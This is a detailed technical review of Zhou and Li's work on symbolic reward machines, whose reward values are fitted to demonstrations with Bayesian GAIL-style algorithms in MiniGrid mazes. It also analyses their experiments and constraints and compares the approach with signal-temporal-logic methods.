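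A limit of this kind makes sense in a maze with many doors, because the machine rewards every unlocking, whether or not it brings the agent closer to the target. An agent that unlocks four doors at 0.5 each earns 2 from the doors alone, while picking up the target might earn 1 and ends the episode. The agent could therefore gain by unlocking doors it doesn't need, which is the same form of reward hacking as opening every door in KeyCorridor.

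Another inequality in the constraint, ?2 ≥ ?4 + ?5 − 2 × ?3, ensures that this limit still allows opening one door and unlocking one. With ?4 = 0.05 and the values from the example, the right side is 0.57, so ?2 = 0.6 would satisfy the inequality. SRM2 would then stop rewarding the search after the second unlocking at the latest.

For each design, Zhou and Li learned the values in the two-room maze and then used the resulting machine to train new agents in the nine-room maze.

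| Design | Rewrites stored rewards | Limits rewards for doors | Two-room maze | Nine-room maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM1 | Yes | No | Best of the three | Worse than both others |
| SRM2 | No | Yes | Worse than SRM1 | Better than SRM1 |
| SRM3 | No | No | Worse than SRM1 | Better than SRM1 |

SRM1, the design that used the temporal rules most directly, therefore performed best in the small maze, where Zhou and Li learned the values, and worst in the larger one. An engineer who could test only in the small maze would have chosen it. In the main text, Zhou and Li report the nine-room result for SRM2, whose agents learned more efficiently than agents with the default reward. They refer to the appendix for the comparison. In the slides for their talk, they write that the learned machines "generalize well in all 3 tasks" and don't mention the result for SRM1.

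### Were the rewards too sparse?

Zhou and Li suggest that the rewriting may leave too few rewards in the larger maze for the agent to learn from. They note that training improved in the designs without the rewriting. This is evidence that the rewriting hurt training there, but they did not separately test whether a shortage of rewards was the cause.

The explanation is plausible because the rewriting deletes more rewards when the agent has to search more. The agent keeps the reward for only one box, however many it opens before it unlocks a door, so it loses little in a maze with two boxes but can lose much more in a maze with more.

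Two features of the designs make the explanation less certain. First, with equal values, SRM1 and SRM3 give the same rewards until the agent unlocks its first door, because nothing triggers the rewriting before then. A lack of rewards therefore can't explain any trouble SRM1's agents had in reaching that first unlocking. Second, the guard limits the number of rewards under SRM3 too. In the worked example, it allows four rewarded acts per door, the same number that SRM1 rewards after rewriting. If an unlocking were worth 1, SRM3 could reward nine acts and SRM1 still only four, so how much sparser SRM1's rewards were depends on the learned values.

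The result for SRM2 is also hard to explain by sparsity alone. SRM2's limit on door rewards can end all rewards for the search after one or two doors, yet SRM2 did better than SRM1 in the nine-room maze. Either the learned ?2 was large enough that the limit rarely applied, or agents can manage with few rewards late in the search.

There are other possible causes. In a larger maze, more steps may pass between opening a box and using its key, so the algorithm may more often update the policy before the rewriting happens. With more balls to move, the rule about the last drop may more often reward the wrong one. The three designs also learned their values separately, and SRM1's values may have suited only the small maze. Training SRM1 and SRM3 with the same values in the nine-room maze would test this last possibility. One could test the sparsity explanation by keeping the rewriting but leaving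 the provisional rewards for unsuccessful searches in place, then checking whether performance recovers.

### The same three designs as programs

The earlier paper has three program sketches for this task, which correspond roughly to the three machines:

- The main sketch, *prog*, rewrites stored rewards like SRM1. It resets every reward since the last unlocking, including any penalties, whereas the description of SRM1 mentions only the five exploratory acts.
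- The sketch *prog1* removes the rewriting, like SRM3.
- The sketch *prog2* adds the limit on rewards for doors, like SRM2. But *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* describes it as the main sketch with this one addition, so on a literal reading it still rewrites rewards, which SRM2 does not.

In this paper, the version with rewriting succeeded in the nine-room maze. Agents trained with *prog*, using values learned in the two-room maze, performed better and needed fewer interactions than agents trained with the default reward. This is compatible with the later result, because a reward can be better than the default and still worse than two alternatives. The two papers also use different algorithms to learn the values. Zhou and Li compared the three sketches with one another only in the two-room maze, so the earlier paper couldn't have shown that the ranking changes in a larger one.

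## Fitting the reward values to demonstrations

The machines for the three tasks leave 5, 8 and 12 values open. With ten candidates for each value, DoorKey has 100,000 combinations, KeyCorridor has 100 million and ObstructedMaze has a trillion. Testing each combination would mean training an agent from scratch. Zhou and Li published two algorithms that avoid this by adjusting the values while a single agent trains.

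### Why gradient descent fails

Engineers usually fit large sets of numbers by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each number would change the error, then moves every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. GAIL and its relatives train their discriminators this way. Zhou and Li give two reasons why it isn't practical to replace the neural reward f inside the discriminator with the machine and adjust the holes directly by gradient descent.

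One problem is that the machine isn't differentiable in the holes that appear in guards. A hole used only as a reward causes no trouble, since raising ?1 by 0.1 raises the reward for the goal by 0.1. But in DoorKey, a small change in the guard hole ?2 usually leaves the number of penalized door closings the same and occasionally makes it jump. The slope is zero between the jumps and undefined at them, so gradient descent gets no information about how ?2 affects the penalties.

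The other reason is that a discriminator trains on small batches of steps from many episodes, but the machine can't score a step without the trajectory that led to it.

### A distribution over reward values

The 2022 algorithm therefore learns a probability distribution q over hole values instead of adjusting the values directly. This distribution is a Gaussian with a mean and a variance for each hole, which a small neural network outputs. The network's input is always the same list of 20 ones, so it in effect just stores the means and variances in adjustable form. The Gaussian is diagonal, so the hole values vary independently, and q can't represent, for example, that a higher reward for picking up the key calls for a larger penalty for dropping it.

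Write l for a machine with all its holes filled. Following Bayesian GAIL, which Jeon, Seo and Kim published in 2018, Zhou and Li treat the origin of each trajectory, expert or agent, as a label that is known in advance. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of l in view of the labels:

p(l | labels) ∝ p(labels | l) · p(l)

The prior p(l) expresses what the designer believes before seeing any demonstration. The other factor is the probability that a discriminator based on l's rewards labels the trajectories correctly.

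The algorithm tries to make q as close as possible to this distribution. It measures the gap by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise. Inserting Bayes' rule shows that minimising the gap is the same as maximising

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(labels | l)] − KL(q ‖ p),

where E_q is the average over machines drawn from q, and ELBO stands for "evidence lower bound". The first term favours values that separate the expert from the agent, and the second keeps q close to the prior.

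The main text of the preprint has a plus sign in front of the divergence. The appendix has the same plus in the first line of its derivation but switches to a minus in the second. The minus is correct, and *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* also uses it. With a plus, moving q further from the prior would improve the score, so values that break the designer's inequalities would score best. The preprint's update rules have a related sign problem. As written, they would increase the losses, because they add the gradients of two quantities that the main text defines as losses. The rules are right if both quantities carry a minus sign, as they do at the end of the appendix's derivation.

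The algorithm is called hierarchical because it puts another layer between the machine and the labels. Zhou and Li assume that the discriminator works with a noisy copy of the machine's rewards, with Gaussian noise ε of variance 1. A neural network f generates candidates for this copy, which leads to a lower bound on the first term of the ELBO:

log p(labels | l) ≥ E[J_adv(f + ε)] − ½ · E[Σₜ (lₜ − fₜ)²]

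Here lₜ and fₜ are the rewards from the machine and the network at step t. J_adv is the quantity that a GAIL discriminator is trained to increase. The discriminator has the fixed form from Fu and colleagues, with f(s, a) + ε in place of f(s, a).

The squared error is the KL divergence between the network's noisy rewards and the machine's. (The preprint adds the same ε to every reward in a trajectory, but the squared error follows only if each step has its own independent noise.)

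Only the squared error contains l, so the demonstrations influence the hole values through f. The network learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, and the machine's rewards move towards the network's.

### The training loop

Each round of the algorithm has five steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment with its current policy, and the algorithm records its trajectories.
2. The algorithm fills the machine with the mean values of the Gaussian, computes the rewards for these trajectories and updates the policy by a standard method such as PPO.
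3. It draws 16 sets of hole values from the Gaussian and computes the rewards that each set would give on the recorded trajectories and the expert's.
4. It updates the network f to separate the expert's steps from the agent's, while keeping f close to the machine's rewards.
5. It updates the Gaussian to reduce the squared error between the machine's rewards and f, with a penalty if the means break an inequality and a small bonus for variance.

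In the slides for their talk, Zhou and Li list the same three updates in a different order, starting with f and ending with the policy.

The agent never receives a reward from f, which is the main difference from methods that use the neural reward itself. Suppose f learns to reward an irrelevant habit, such as the expert always turning left at a wall. An ordinary adversarial method would then reward the agent for turning left. The DoorKey machine has no hole for turning, so it can't pass this reward on. It can only pass on what f has learned about picking up and dropping the key, unlocking and closing the door, and reaching the goal.

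### One update with two holes

To improve the Gaussian, the algorithm needs to know how the average squared error would change if the means changed. It estimates this from the sampled values, using the slope of log q at each sample:

gradient ≈ (1/K) · Σₖ error(lₖ) · ∇ log q(lₖ)

K is the number of samples. The algorithm has to run the machine to get the errors, but it never has to differentiate it.

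A made-up example with K = 2 uses the DoorKey values for picking up the key (?4) and dropping it (?5). Their means are 0.1 and −0.2, and both have a standard deviation of 0.1. The slope of log q with respect to a mean is the sample's distance from the mean divided by the variance. For samples 0.1 above or below the mean, the slope is ±0.1 / 0.01 = ±10.

| Sample | ?4 | ?5 | Squared error | Slope for ?4 | Slope for ?5 |
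|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1 | +10 | −10 |
| Second | 0.0 | −0.1 | 3 | −10 | +10 |

The estimated gradient for ?4 is ½ × (1 × 10 − 3 × 10) = −10, and for ?5 it is +10. The algorithm moves each mean against its gradient. If we treat the means as directly adjustable and use the preprint's step size of 0.0003, the new means are 0.103 and −0.203, slightly closer to the sample with the smaller error.

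An estimate from so few samples is noisy because it attributes the whole set's error to every value in it. If the first sample had a smaller error only because of its ?4, the update would still change ?5. Averaging over many rounds reduces this noise.

### What a fitted value measures

The network f outputs the logarithm of a probability over actions, so its rewards are never positive, whereas the machine gives a reward of 0 at most steps. To make the two comparable, the algorithm also learns a constant and subtracts it from the machine's rewards before computing the squared error. The agent still receives the original rewards.

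If we ignore the inequalities and assume that the constant applies to every step, as it does in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, the best fit for a hole that appears only as a reward is the average of f at the steps where the event happens, minus the average of f at the steps where the machine gives no reward. This is because a squared error is smallest at the average.

Suppose f averages −1.5 at uneventful steps, −0.5 when the agent picks up the key, −4 when it drops the key and −0.6 when it reaches the goal. The fitted values are then 1 for picking up the key, −2.5 for dropping it and 0.9 for reaching the goal. The penalty for dropping the key is large because an untrained agent often drops it before unlocking the door and an expert never does, so f learns to assign low values to those steps. If an event occurs in neither the expert's nor the agent's trajectories, the squared error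 does not constrain its value.

The squared error alone does not favour higher values for later milestones. In theory, f approaches the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes an action. In this example, an expert next to the key picks it up about as reliably as it steps onto an adjacent goal tile, so both events can end up with similar values, even though only reaching the goal completes the task. The inequality that makes ?1 at least as large as every other value would correct the order here. Actual fitted values will differ from these averages because f also moves towards the machine.

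### The constraint as a prior

Zhou and Li encode the inequalities in the prior p(l), which is uniform over the machines that satisfy the symbolic constraint and zero for all others. The relative posterior probabilities of the permitted values therefore depend only on the demonstrations. A forbidden set of values has zero posterior probability regardless of the number of demonstrations, because Bayes' rule multiplies its likelihood by a prior of zero.

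Suppose three candidate machines all give a reward of 0.1 for picking up the key, but their penalties for dropping it are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The first violates ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0, so its probability is zero even if it separates the expert from the agent better than the other two. If the labels are twice as likely under the third machine as under the second, the third has a probability of 2/3 and the second 1/3.

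With real-valued holes, this prior causes two problems. The permitted region is a cone that extends to infinity, so a uniform distribution over it can't have a total probability of 1. Limiting each value to a range such as −1 to 1 would fix this. More seriously, a Gaussian gives some probability to every region of space, including the forbidden one, and the KL divergence is infinite whenever q gives probability to something the prior rules out. The ELBO is therefore minus infinity for every Gaussian and can't be used to choose between them.

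The implementation replaces the divergence with a penalty on the means. It writes each inequality as u ≤ 0, evaluates u at the means and computes

penalty = log(1 + exp(max(0, u))).

For the inequality ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0, this gives:

| Mean of ?4 | Mean of ?5 | u | Penalty | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.798 | 0.55 |
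| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.313 | 0.73 |

The 0.693 in the first two rows is constant, so it has no effect; only the slope moves the means. Both papers use a penalty weight of 10⁸, so the violation in the third row adds about 10.5 million to the loss, and the squared error would have to fall by as much to compensate. In practice, the demonstrations don't affect the direction of the update until the means satisfy the inequality again.

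The weight of 10⁸ is too large for a plain gradient step to be useful. Multiplying it by the slope of 0.55 and the step size of 0.0003 gives a step that would move both means to about −16,500. Most neural network optimisers rescale large gradients, which would make this a small step in the same direction. The hyperparameter tables in the two papers don't name the optimiser.

Individual samples can still violate the constraint. With means of 0.1 and −0.2 and standard deviations of 0.1, the penalty has no effect, but the sum of the two values is positive in 24% of samples, or about 4 of the 16 in each round. If fitting the demonstrations moves the means to the boundary, half of the samples violate the inequality. These violations are less serious because the agent trains only on the means, and the other samples are used only to estimate the gradient. The means can also violate an inequality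 temporarily, for instance at the start of training, because the penalty acts only after a violation.

A designer could guarantee that an inequality holds by building it into the parameters. If the network output a number x and the algorithm set ?5 to −?4 − x², every sample would satisfy ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0. The inequalities in these tasks are simple enough for this, although a long list of inequalities with many shared holes would need more care.

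### Running the counters once

Each round compares 16 sets of values on every recorded trajectory. Running the complete machine 16 times would take a lot of computation, because it searches the agent's past for events and, in ObstructedMaze, rewrites stored rewards. Both algorithms avoid this by running the machine once with its holes unfilled.

For a DoorKey trajectory, the result is a list of small formulas. If the agent closes the door for the third time at step 40, the entry for that step is "?3 if 3 × ?3 + ?2 > 0, otherwise 0". The algorithm can then insert all 16 sets of values into the list with only a little arithmetic.

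This works for any procedure that doesn't depend on the holes, such as counting how often the agent has opened a door. But the algorithm has to compute the KeyCorridor counter of rewarded door openings separately for each set of hole values, because whether the machine rewards an opening depends on a guard that contains holes.

### The 2021 algorithm: deceiving the discriminator

The earlier algorithm in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* uses the same kind of Gaussian, the same penalty and a policy that trains on the mean values. It differs in how it evaluates a candidate program, which competes with the neural reward f, whereas the machine in the 2022 algorithm imitates f.

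The algorithm first turns a reward program l into a distribution over trajectories:

p(τ | l) = p(τ) · exp(l(τ)) / Z

Here τ is a trajectory, p(τ) is its probability under the environment's dynamics, l(τ) is its total reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If two trajectories have the same p(τ), one with a total reward of 1.5 is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely as one with a total of 0. If the program's rewards are right, the expert's trajectories should follow this distribution.

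A discriminator tests whether it does. At each step, it compares the neural reward with the program's reward and outputs

exp(fₜ) / (exp(fₜ) + exp(lₜ))

as the probability that the step is the expert's. The algorithm trains f to make this classification correct. It then changes the Gaussian so that the classification goes wrong, with the program's trajectories passing for the expert's and the expert's for the program's. A good program is one whose trajectories even the best discriminator can't tell from the demonstrations.

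The algorithm's trajectories come from the agent's current policy, not from p(τ | l). It corrects for this by importance sampling, which gives each trajectory a weight proportional to exp(l(τ)) / π(τ), where π(τ) is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions taken. It then scales the weights to sum to 1.

These weights can be very uneven in long episodes. Suppose two 100-step trajectories have the same total reward, but the policy gave each action a probability of 0.5 in the first and 0.6 in the second. The first trajectory's weight is then 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, times the second's, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the first. The 2022 algorithm doesn't need these weights because it computes the squared error directly on the available trajectories.

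### What the theorems prove

Training changes f to increase J_adv and changes the policy to decrease it. In their main theoretical result in the 2022 preprint, Zhou and Li prove that this process has a stationary point where f equals the logarithm of the expert's policy and the agent's policy equals the expert's. At that point, no small change to f can increase J_adv, nor can a small change to the agent's policy decrease it.

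The theorem is needed because of the noise, since the noise-free result was already known for the discriminator that the algorithm builds on. When agent and expert match, the noisy discriminator outputs exp(ε) / (1 + exp(ε)) instead of 0.5. The slope with respect to f then depends on the average of (1 − exp(ε)) / (1 + exp(ε)). This average is zero because ε and −ε are equally likely and their contributions cancel, so the noise doesn't shift the stationary point. The proof assumes that each state-action pair appears in the demonstrations exactly as often as the expert's policy would produce it, which a few recorded episodes can only approximate.

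The result doesn't imply that training reaches this point. For example, when one player picks x to minimize x·y and the other picks y to maximize it, x = y = 0 is a stationary point. But if both players repeatedly take small gradient steps at the same time, they spiral away from it.

A larger gap is that the theorem covers neither the machine nor the symbolic constraint. It describes a contest in which the policy trains against the discriminator, but in the actual algorithm the policy trains on the machine's rewards. The two would agree if the machine could reproduce the logarithm of the expert's policy at every step, but it can't, because it has only five values and gives no reward at most steps. The fitted values are therefore a compromise, and no theorem shows that an agent trained on them will behave like the expert.

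The theorem also doesn't show that the algorithm recovers the expert's true reward. Suppose an expert always takes the same action in each state. A reward equal to the logarithm of its policy is then log 1 = 0 at every step it takes, including the step onto the goal tile. Both this reward and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal make the expert's behaviour optimal, but only the second identifies what the expert was trying to achieve.

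*Programmatic Reward Design by Example* acknowledges that the designer's sketch may contain no program that matches the expert. Its theorem concerns sampling error and bounds how far an importance-weighted estimate for one fixed program is likely to be from the true average. The theorem applies to a variant that uses two separate batches of trajectories, while the main algorithm uses one. The bound contains the square of the smallest probability that the policy gives to any trajectory. With 12 steps and six equally likely actions at each step, that probability is 1 in 2.2 billion. For a program with total rewards near zero, the bound would require more than 10¹⁸ sampled trajectories to give a useful guarantee.

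## What the experiments show about the constraints

No theorem guarantees that the fitted values will train a good agent, so the case for the method rests on experiments. Zhou and Li ran similar experiments for both papers, in 2021 and 2022, using the learning algorithms of that time. They recorded ten expert trajectories in a small version of each task: an 8 × 8 DoorKey grid, a KeyCorridor maze with 3-tile rooms and the two-room ObstructedMaze.

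Two algorithms trained the agents. PPO is a general-purpose method that explores only through the randomness of its policy. AGAC, which Flet-Berliac and colleagues published in 2021, adds a bonus for actions that a second network fails to predict. According to *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, AGAC had the best previous results on KeyCorridor with the default reward.

Zhou and Li scored every agent by the default reward, regardless of which reward it was trained on. They averaged this score over recent episodes and plotted the average against the number of steps taken in the environment. An average of 0.8 in KeyCorridor could come from an agent that always succeeds and uses 22% of the allowed steps, or from one that succeeds in 88% of episodes and uses 10% of the allowed steps when it does.

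### Faster than the default reward

In all three small mazes, agents that trained while the algorithm was still fitting the values reached high returns in fewer steps than agents that used the same learning algorithm with the default reward. Zhou and Li then froze the learned values and used them to train new agents in a 16 × 16 DoorKey grid, two larger KeyCorridor mazes and the nine-room ObstructedMaze. These agents also needed fewer steps than agents with the default reward, not counting the steps spent learning the values in the small maze.

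The size of the gain is hard to determine because Zhou and Li present learning curves without giving a ratio or the number of training runs behind each curve. They also tried two network designs for the agent, one that sees the last four frames and one with a recurrent memory, and reported only the better one in each case.

One result in the 2022 appendix doesn't fit the others. In a maze labelled KeyCorridorS4R4, agents with the learned values needed about as many steps as agents with the default reward. The label may be a typing error, since both papers use it for one test and S4R3 elsewhere. If so, the appendix contradicts the main text, which reports that agents with the learned values needed significantly fewer steps in S4R3. If the maze did have four rows, the gain disappeared in a maze with more rooms, as one would expect if the machine rewards only a limited number of door openings.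 But in the corresponding test in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, agents with the learned values did better than agents with the default reward.

### What the baselines had to work with

The 2022 paper compares the method with these alternatives in the small mazes:

| Method | Demonstrations | Event predicates and counters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO or AGAC with the default reward | No | No | Lower returns, more steps |
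| RIDE with the default reward | No | No | Close to zero in all three tasks |
| GAIL or GAN-GCL | Yes | No | Close to zero in all three tasks |
| Symbolic reward machine with learned values | Yes | Yes | High returns, fewest steps |

RIDE adds a bonus for actions that change the agent's surroundings. GAN-GCL is related to GAIL and also learns a neural reward from demonstrations.

GAIL had the same ten demonstrations as the symbolic reward machine, and its reward network had the same architecture as the network f. But GAIL's network received only the agent's observations, so it would have had to learn from ten episodes that keys and locked doors matter, while the machine received "the agent picked up the key" as a ready-made event. The gap between GAIL and the machine therefore measures the combined value of the events, counters, internal states and inequalities, most of which are human input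 that GAIL lacked.

A fairer test would give GAIL's discriminator the event predicates and counters as extra inputs. Another would fit an ordinary reward machine to the same demonstrations, since Zhou and Li tried one only with hand-set values. They also report GAIL and GAN-GCL only with PPO, so AGAC's extra exploration might have helped both methods.

The result for RIDE is odd. Zhou and Li describe it as competitive and widely used on MiniGrid tasks, yet it scored close to zero even in DoorKey. It may have needed longer training or different settings.

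In their talk slides, Zhou and Li add that their machines give relatively sparse rewards, while the baselines use or generate dense ones. This is true of GAIL, which rewards the agent at every step, and it suggests that a few well-placed rewards can be more useful than many uninformative ones. But the default reward is even sparser than the machines' rewards, so sparseness doesn't explain the machines' advantage over it.

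### Taking the inequalities away

Other experiments keep the machine and change only what determines its values, so they come closer to isolating the designer's contribution. The last row of the table comes from the larger mazes and the other rows from the small ones.

| What determines the values | DoorKey | KeyCorridor | ObstructedMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and full constraint | High return | High return | High return |
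| Demonstrations and sign-only constraint | Not tested | Similar return, in fewer steps (2022) or with less stable training (2021) | Similar return |
| Demonstrations alone | High return, more steps | No high return | No high return |
| Full constraint alone (random values) | Some gain over the default reward | No learning (2022) or slower than the default reward (2021) | Good start, then decline (2021) |

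In DoorKey, the demonstrations were enough to produce a good agent without any inequalities. *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* calls this strong evidence for the algorithm, because the values came from the demonstrations alone. But it also reports that this agent needed almost as many steps as one with the default reward for reaching the goal. In that test, the program and the demonstrations together gained almost nothing over the default reward, and the speed-up appeared only when Zhou and Li added the inequalities.

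Without inequalities, the algorithm didn't produce a high return in the two harder tasks. Zhou and Li don't explain why, but a plausible cause is that some values start with the wrong sign. The agent trains on the mean values from the first round, before the demonstrations have influenced them much. If each mean is equally likely to start positive or negative, the chance that all the signs are right is 1 in 32 for the five values in DoorKey and 1 in 256 for the eight in KeyCorridor. An agent that starts with a penalty for picking up the key learns not to pick it up. It then rarely reaches the later stages of the task, so its own trajectories contain little information about the values there.

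This would also explain why the sign-only constraint was enough to restore performance. It requires, for example, that the reward for picking up the key be zero or more and the reward for closing a door be zero or less, but it doesn't compare the two.

The relational inequalities are strong constraints. If each of the eight values in KeyCorridor can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the sign conditions leave 1/256 of all combinations, and the relational inequalities leave about 1 in 172 of those. Yet in the 2022 experiment, agents reached a similar return in fewer steps without the relational inequalities. Zhou and Li conclude that these inequalities probably ruled out some good values.

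The experiment removed four kinds of inequality at once, so it doesn't show which one was harmful. The overly strict inequality about dropping an unused key is a likely candidate.

In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, training was less stable with the sign-only constraint than with the full constraint, though agents with the sign-only constraint still learned faster than agents with the default reward. The two experiments used different algorithms to fit the values and different agents (PPO with stacked frames in 2022, AGAC with a recurrent memory in 2021). Either difference could explain the disagreement, so it would be premature to say that relational inequalities help or harm in general.

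The signs express judgements about which events are good or bad, and none of the printed temporal rules contains such a judgement. The relational inequalities draw somewhat more on the rules, at least for picking up and dropping the key. The 2022 evidence therefore suggests that the inequalities the method needed in the harder tasks were the ones least based on the temporal rules. The rules may still have been useful for designing the machine itself, which stayed in place throughout.

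### Values that satisfy the inequalities by chance

If the inequalities contain most of the information, almost any values that satisfy them should work. To test this, Zhou and Li switched off the part of the algorithm that learns from demonstrations and kept only the penalty for breaking an inequality. For each task, they generated three sets of values this way and trained agents on them in a larger maze.

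*Programmatic Reward Design by Example* reports that in the 16 × 16 DoorKey grid, all three sets led to higher returns in fewer steps than the default reward, though the learned values did better. In KeyCorridor, the 2022 agents with random values learned nothing, and the 2021 agents needed more steps than with the default reward.

Some permitted values would mislead an agent in KeyCorridor. The constraint sets a minimum for the penalty for dropping an unused key but no maximum, so it allows a reward of 0.1 for finding the key and a penalty of 1 for dropping it. If an untrained agent drops the key with a probability of 1/6 at each step, it holds on to the key for 20 steps only 2.6% of the time. Finding the key therefore reduces its total reward by about 0.87 on average, and it will probably learn to avoid the key. Demonstrations can correct this because the expert always picks up the key.

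Only the 2021 paper runs this test in the nine-room ObstructedMaze. Early in training, agents with random values did about as well there as agents with learned values. As training continued, the returns of the agents with random values tended to fall, while the others' did not. A default reward that falls during training is consistent with reward hacking, but this is a guess, because *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* doesn't describe what these agents did.

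The random values are also a small sample, with only three sets per task, and the procedure doesn't draw them evenly from the permitted region. The penalty stops changing the values once every inequality holds, so they may end up close to the boundary, where a reward and its matching penalty barely cancel. A larger sample might contain sets that work well in KeyCorridor. The revised hand-set values, which broke two or three of the inequalities, did train agents there.

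### How many demonstrations are enough

Zhou and Li also reduced the number of demonstrations from ten to one. In both papers, this made no real difference to the number of steps an agent needed to reach a return of 0.8 in DoorKey and KeyCorridor. The 2022 appendix repeats the test with no constraints in DoorKey and only sign constraints in KeyCorridor, and one demonstration was again about as good as ten. Zhou and Li note that such efficiency isn't unusual, since GAIL achieves something similar on certain control tasks.

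The algorithm can learn from one successful KeyCorridor episode because it has only a few numbers to learn, and the episode usually contains an example of every event that should earn a reward: opening a door, picking up the key, unlocking, dropping the key and picking up the ball. The algorithm gets examples of mistakes from the agent's own trajectories.

The demonstrations may still matter even though one is as good as ten. The closest thing to a test with no demonstrations used random values, which failed in KeyCorridor. But the comparison isn't clean, because Zhou and Li kept the random values fixed and tested them in a larger maze, while the learned values changed as the agent trained in the small one.

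The papers disagree about ObstructedMaze:

- In the 2022 paper, a single demonstration was enough for a return of at least 0.7.
- In the 2021 paper, performance changed little down to six demonstrations and then dropped drastically. *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* suggests that the complexity of the task may be the reason.

Both papers used the same task, so complexity can't be the whole explanation. The 2022 algorithm may be more robust when data are scarce, because it doesn't use importance weights. The papers also use different measures. The 2022 test records when the agent first passes a threshold, so it could miss a decline in the final level. An engineer who uses the 2021 algorithm on a task of this size should record at least six demonstrations.

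### What no experiment varied

None of the experiments varies only the temporal rules. The three designs for ObstructedMaze come closest, because only one of them uses the rules to rewrite stored rewards, but their ranking reversed between the small and the large maze. In a direct test, several engineers would each write a machine, with half given the formulas and half given only a description of the task. The same algorithm would then fit every machine to the same demonstrations.

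Zhou and Li also tested the method only when the designer was right about the task, so we don't know how much worse it performs when the designer is wrong. To find out, they could have given the designer a false rule, such as that the agent must drop the key before unlocking the door, built the reward from it, and checked whether the demonstrations corrected the mistake.

The experiments also don't measure engineering time, only the agent's steps. The method is worth using if writing the machine and the inequalities takes less work than adjusting reward values by hand. The programs in the 2021 paper give a rough idea of the writing effort. The DoorKey program has about 15 lines and the ObstructedMaze program at least 41, not counting the helper functions that search the agent's past. Zhou and Li also wrote three versions of the ObstructedMaze program. Both papers list reducing this human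 effort as future work.

No other group appears to have published a replication, and the closest later work addresses a different problem. For example, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers the machine itself, which Zhou and Li leave to the engineer, from optimal behaviour without access to its rewards or internal states.

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) uses the term "symbolic reward machine" differently, for machines whose guards are formulas over the agent's raw observations. This design is meant to remove the need for a labelling function, which users of ordinary reward machines have to write for each environment and task. In the paper's tests, these machines outperformed standard reinforcement learning and matched existing reward machine methods. This suggests that in some environments people may not need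 to write the code that recognises events. The results don't show whether demonstrations and inequalities are a good way to set the reward values.

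## Other ways to combine temporal rules with demonstrations

Zhou and Li's learning algorithm doesn't receive the temporal rules, so it can't detect when a demonstration breaks one. Other researchers give the algorithm the rules, either to grade the demonstrations or as part of the inverse problem. Some have the algorithm find the rules itself.

### Grading imperfect demonstrations

A non-expert may hit an obstacle during a demonstration or stop short of the goal. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, grade such demonstrations against human-written rules. Signal temporal logic (STL) works with measured quantities such as distances and speeds. Its basic formulas have the form f > 0, where f is a number computed at one time step. Its temporal operators carry time intervals, so a rule can require the robot to reach the goal within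 nine steps.

Every STL formula also has a robustness value, which measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or breaks it. For a basic formula, this value is f itself. "Not" changes the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "always" takes the smallest value over the interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. In their gridworld tests, Puranic and colleagues require the robot to always stay at least 1 cell from any obstacle and to eventually be less than 1 cell from the goal. A made-up path of four steps gives:

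| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest obstacle, minus 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (smallest) |
| 1 minus distance to goal | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (largest) |

The path never touches an obstacle, but its robustness for the obstacle rule is 0 because it passes right beside one. The printed algorithm classifies a demonstration as good only if this value is above 0, so it would classify this path as bad. Lowering the rule's distance threshold from 1 cell to 0.5 would allow the same cells and raise the path's robustness to 0.5.

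Robustness is most useful when there is a distance to measure. For "unlock the door only after finding the key", a designer could set each event predicate to 1 or −1, but robustness would then indicate only whether a trajectory followed the rule. In ObstructedMaze, where no agent can break this rule, every trajectory would get the same score.

### From grades to a reward

Puranic and colleagues weight rules by importance, distinguishing hard rules, such as avoiding obstacles, from soft ones, such as reaching the goal quickly. A person draws a graph with an arrow from each rule to the rules that depend on it. A rule's raw weight is the total number of rules minus the number of its ancestors in the graph. A softmax then turns the raw weights into positive numbers that sum to 1. If there are two rules and one depends on the other, the raw weights of 2 and 1 become 0.73 and 0.27.

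Here are three made-up demonstrations:

| Demonstration | Avoids obstacles (weight 0.73) | Reaches the goal (weight 0.27) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays two cells from obstacles, reaches the goal | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Stays two cells from obstacles, stops two cells short | 1 | −1 | 0.46 |
| Hits an obstacle, reaches the goal | −1 | 1 | −0.46 |

With equal weights, the last two would tie at 0. The graph is what puts the safe failure ahead of the unsafe success.

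The algorithm turns each total into rewards for individual cells. In a good demonstration of eight steps, the first cell gets 1/8 of the total, the second gets 2/8, and the reward keeps rising to the end of the path. In a bad demonstration, only the cells where the robot broke a hard rule get a reward, which is normally negative. The algorithm then multiplies each demonstration's rewards by its rank, adds them up and normalizes the result.

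This procedure can assign the wrong rewards in two ways. The demonstration that stops short breaks no hard rule, so the algorithm treats it as good and gives its highest reward to the cell where the person gave up. In the example, this does little harm because the complete demonstration has a higher total and rank. Multiplying by rank can reverse the order of two bad demonstrations. If their totals are −0.6 (rank 1) and −0.4 (rank 2), the products are −0.6 and −0.8, so the milder violation gets the larger penalty.

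The paper calls these rewards non-Markovian because each total depends on a whole demonstration, but the result is a map with one number per cell. A robot that returns to a cell collects the same number again, so the map can't reward only the first pick-up of a key. For tasks with several goals, the algorithm tracks progress outside the reward. It learns a separate route for each leg, tries every order of the goals and picks the one that best satisfies the soft rules. The number of possible orders grows quickly, from 2 for two goals to 120 for five.

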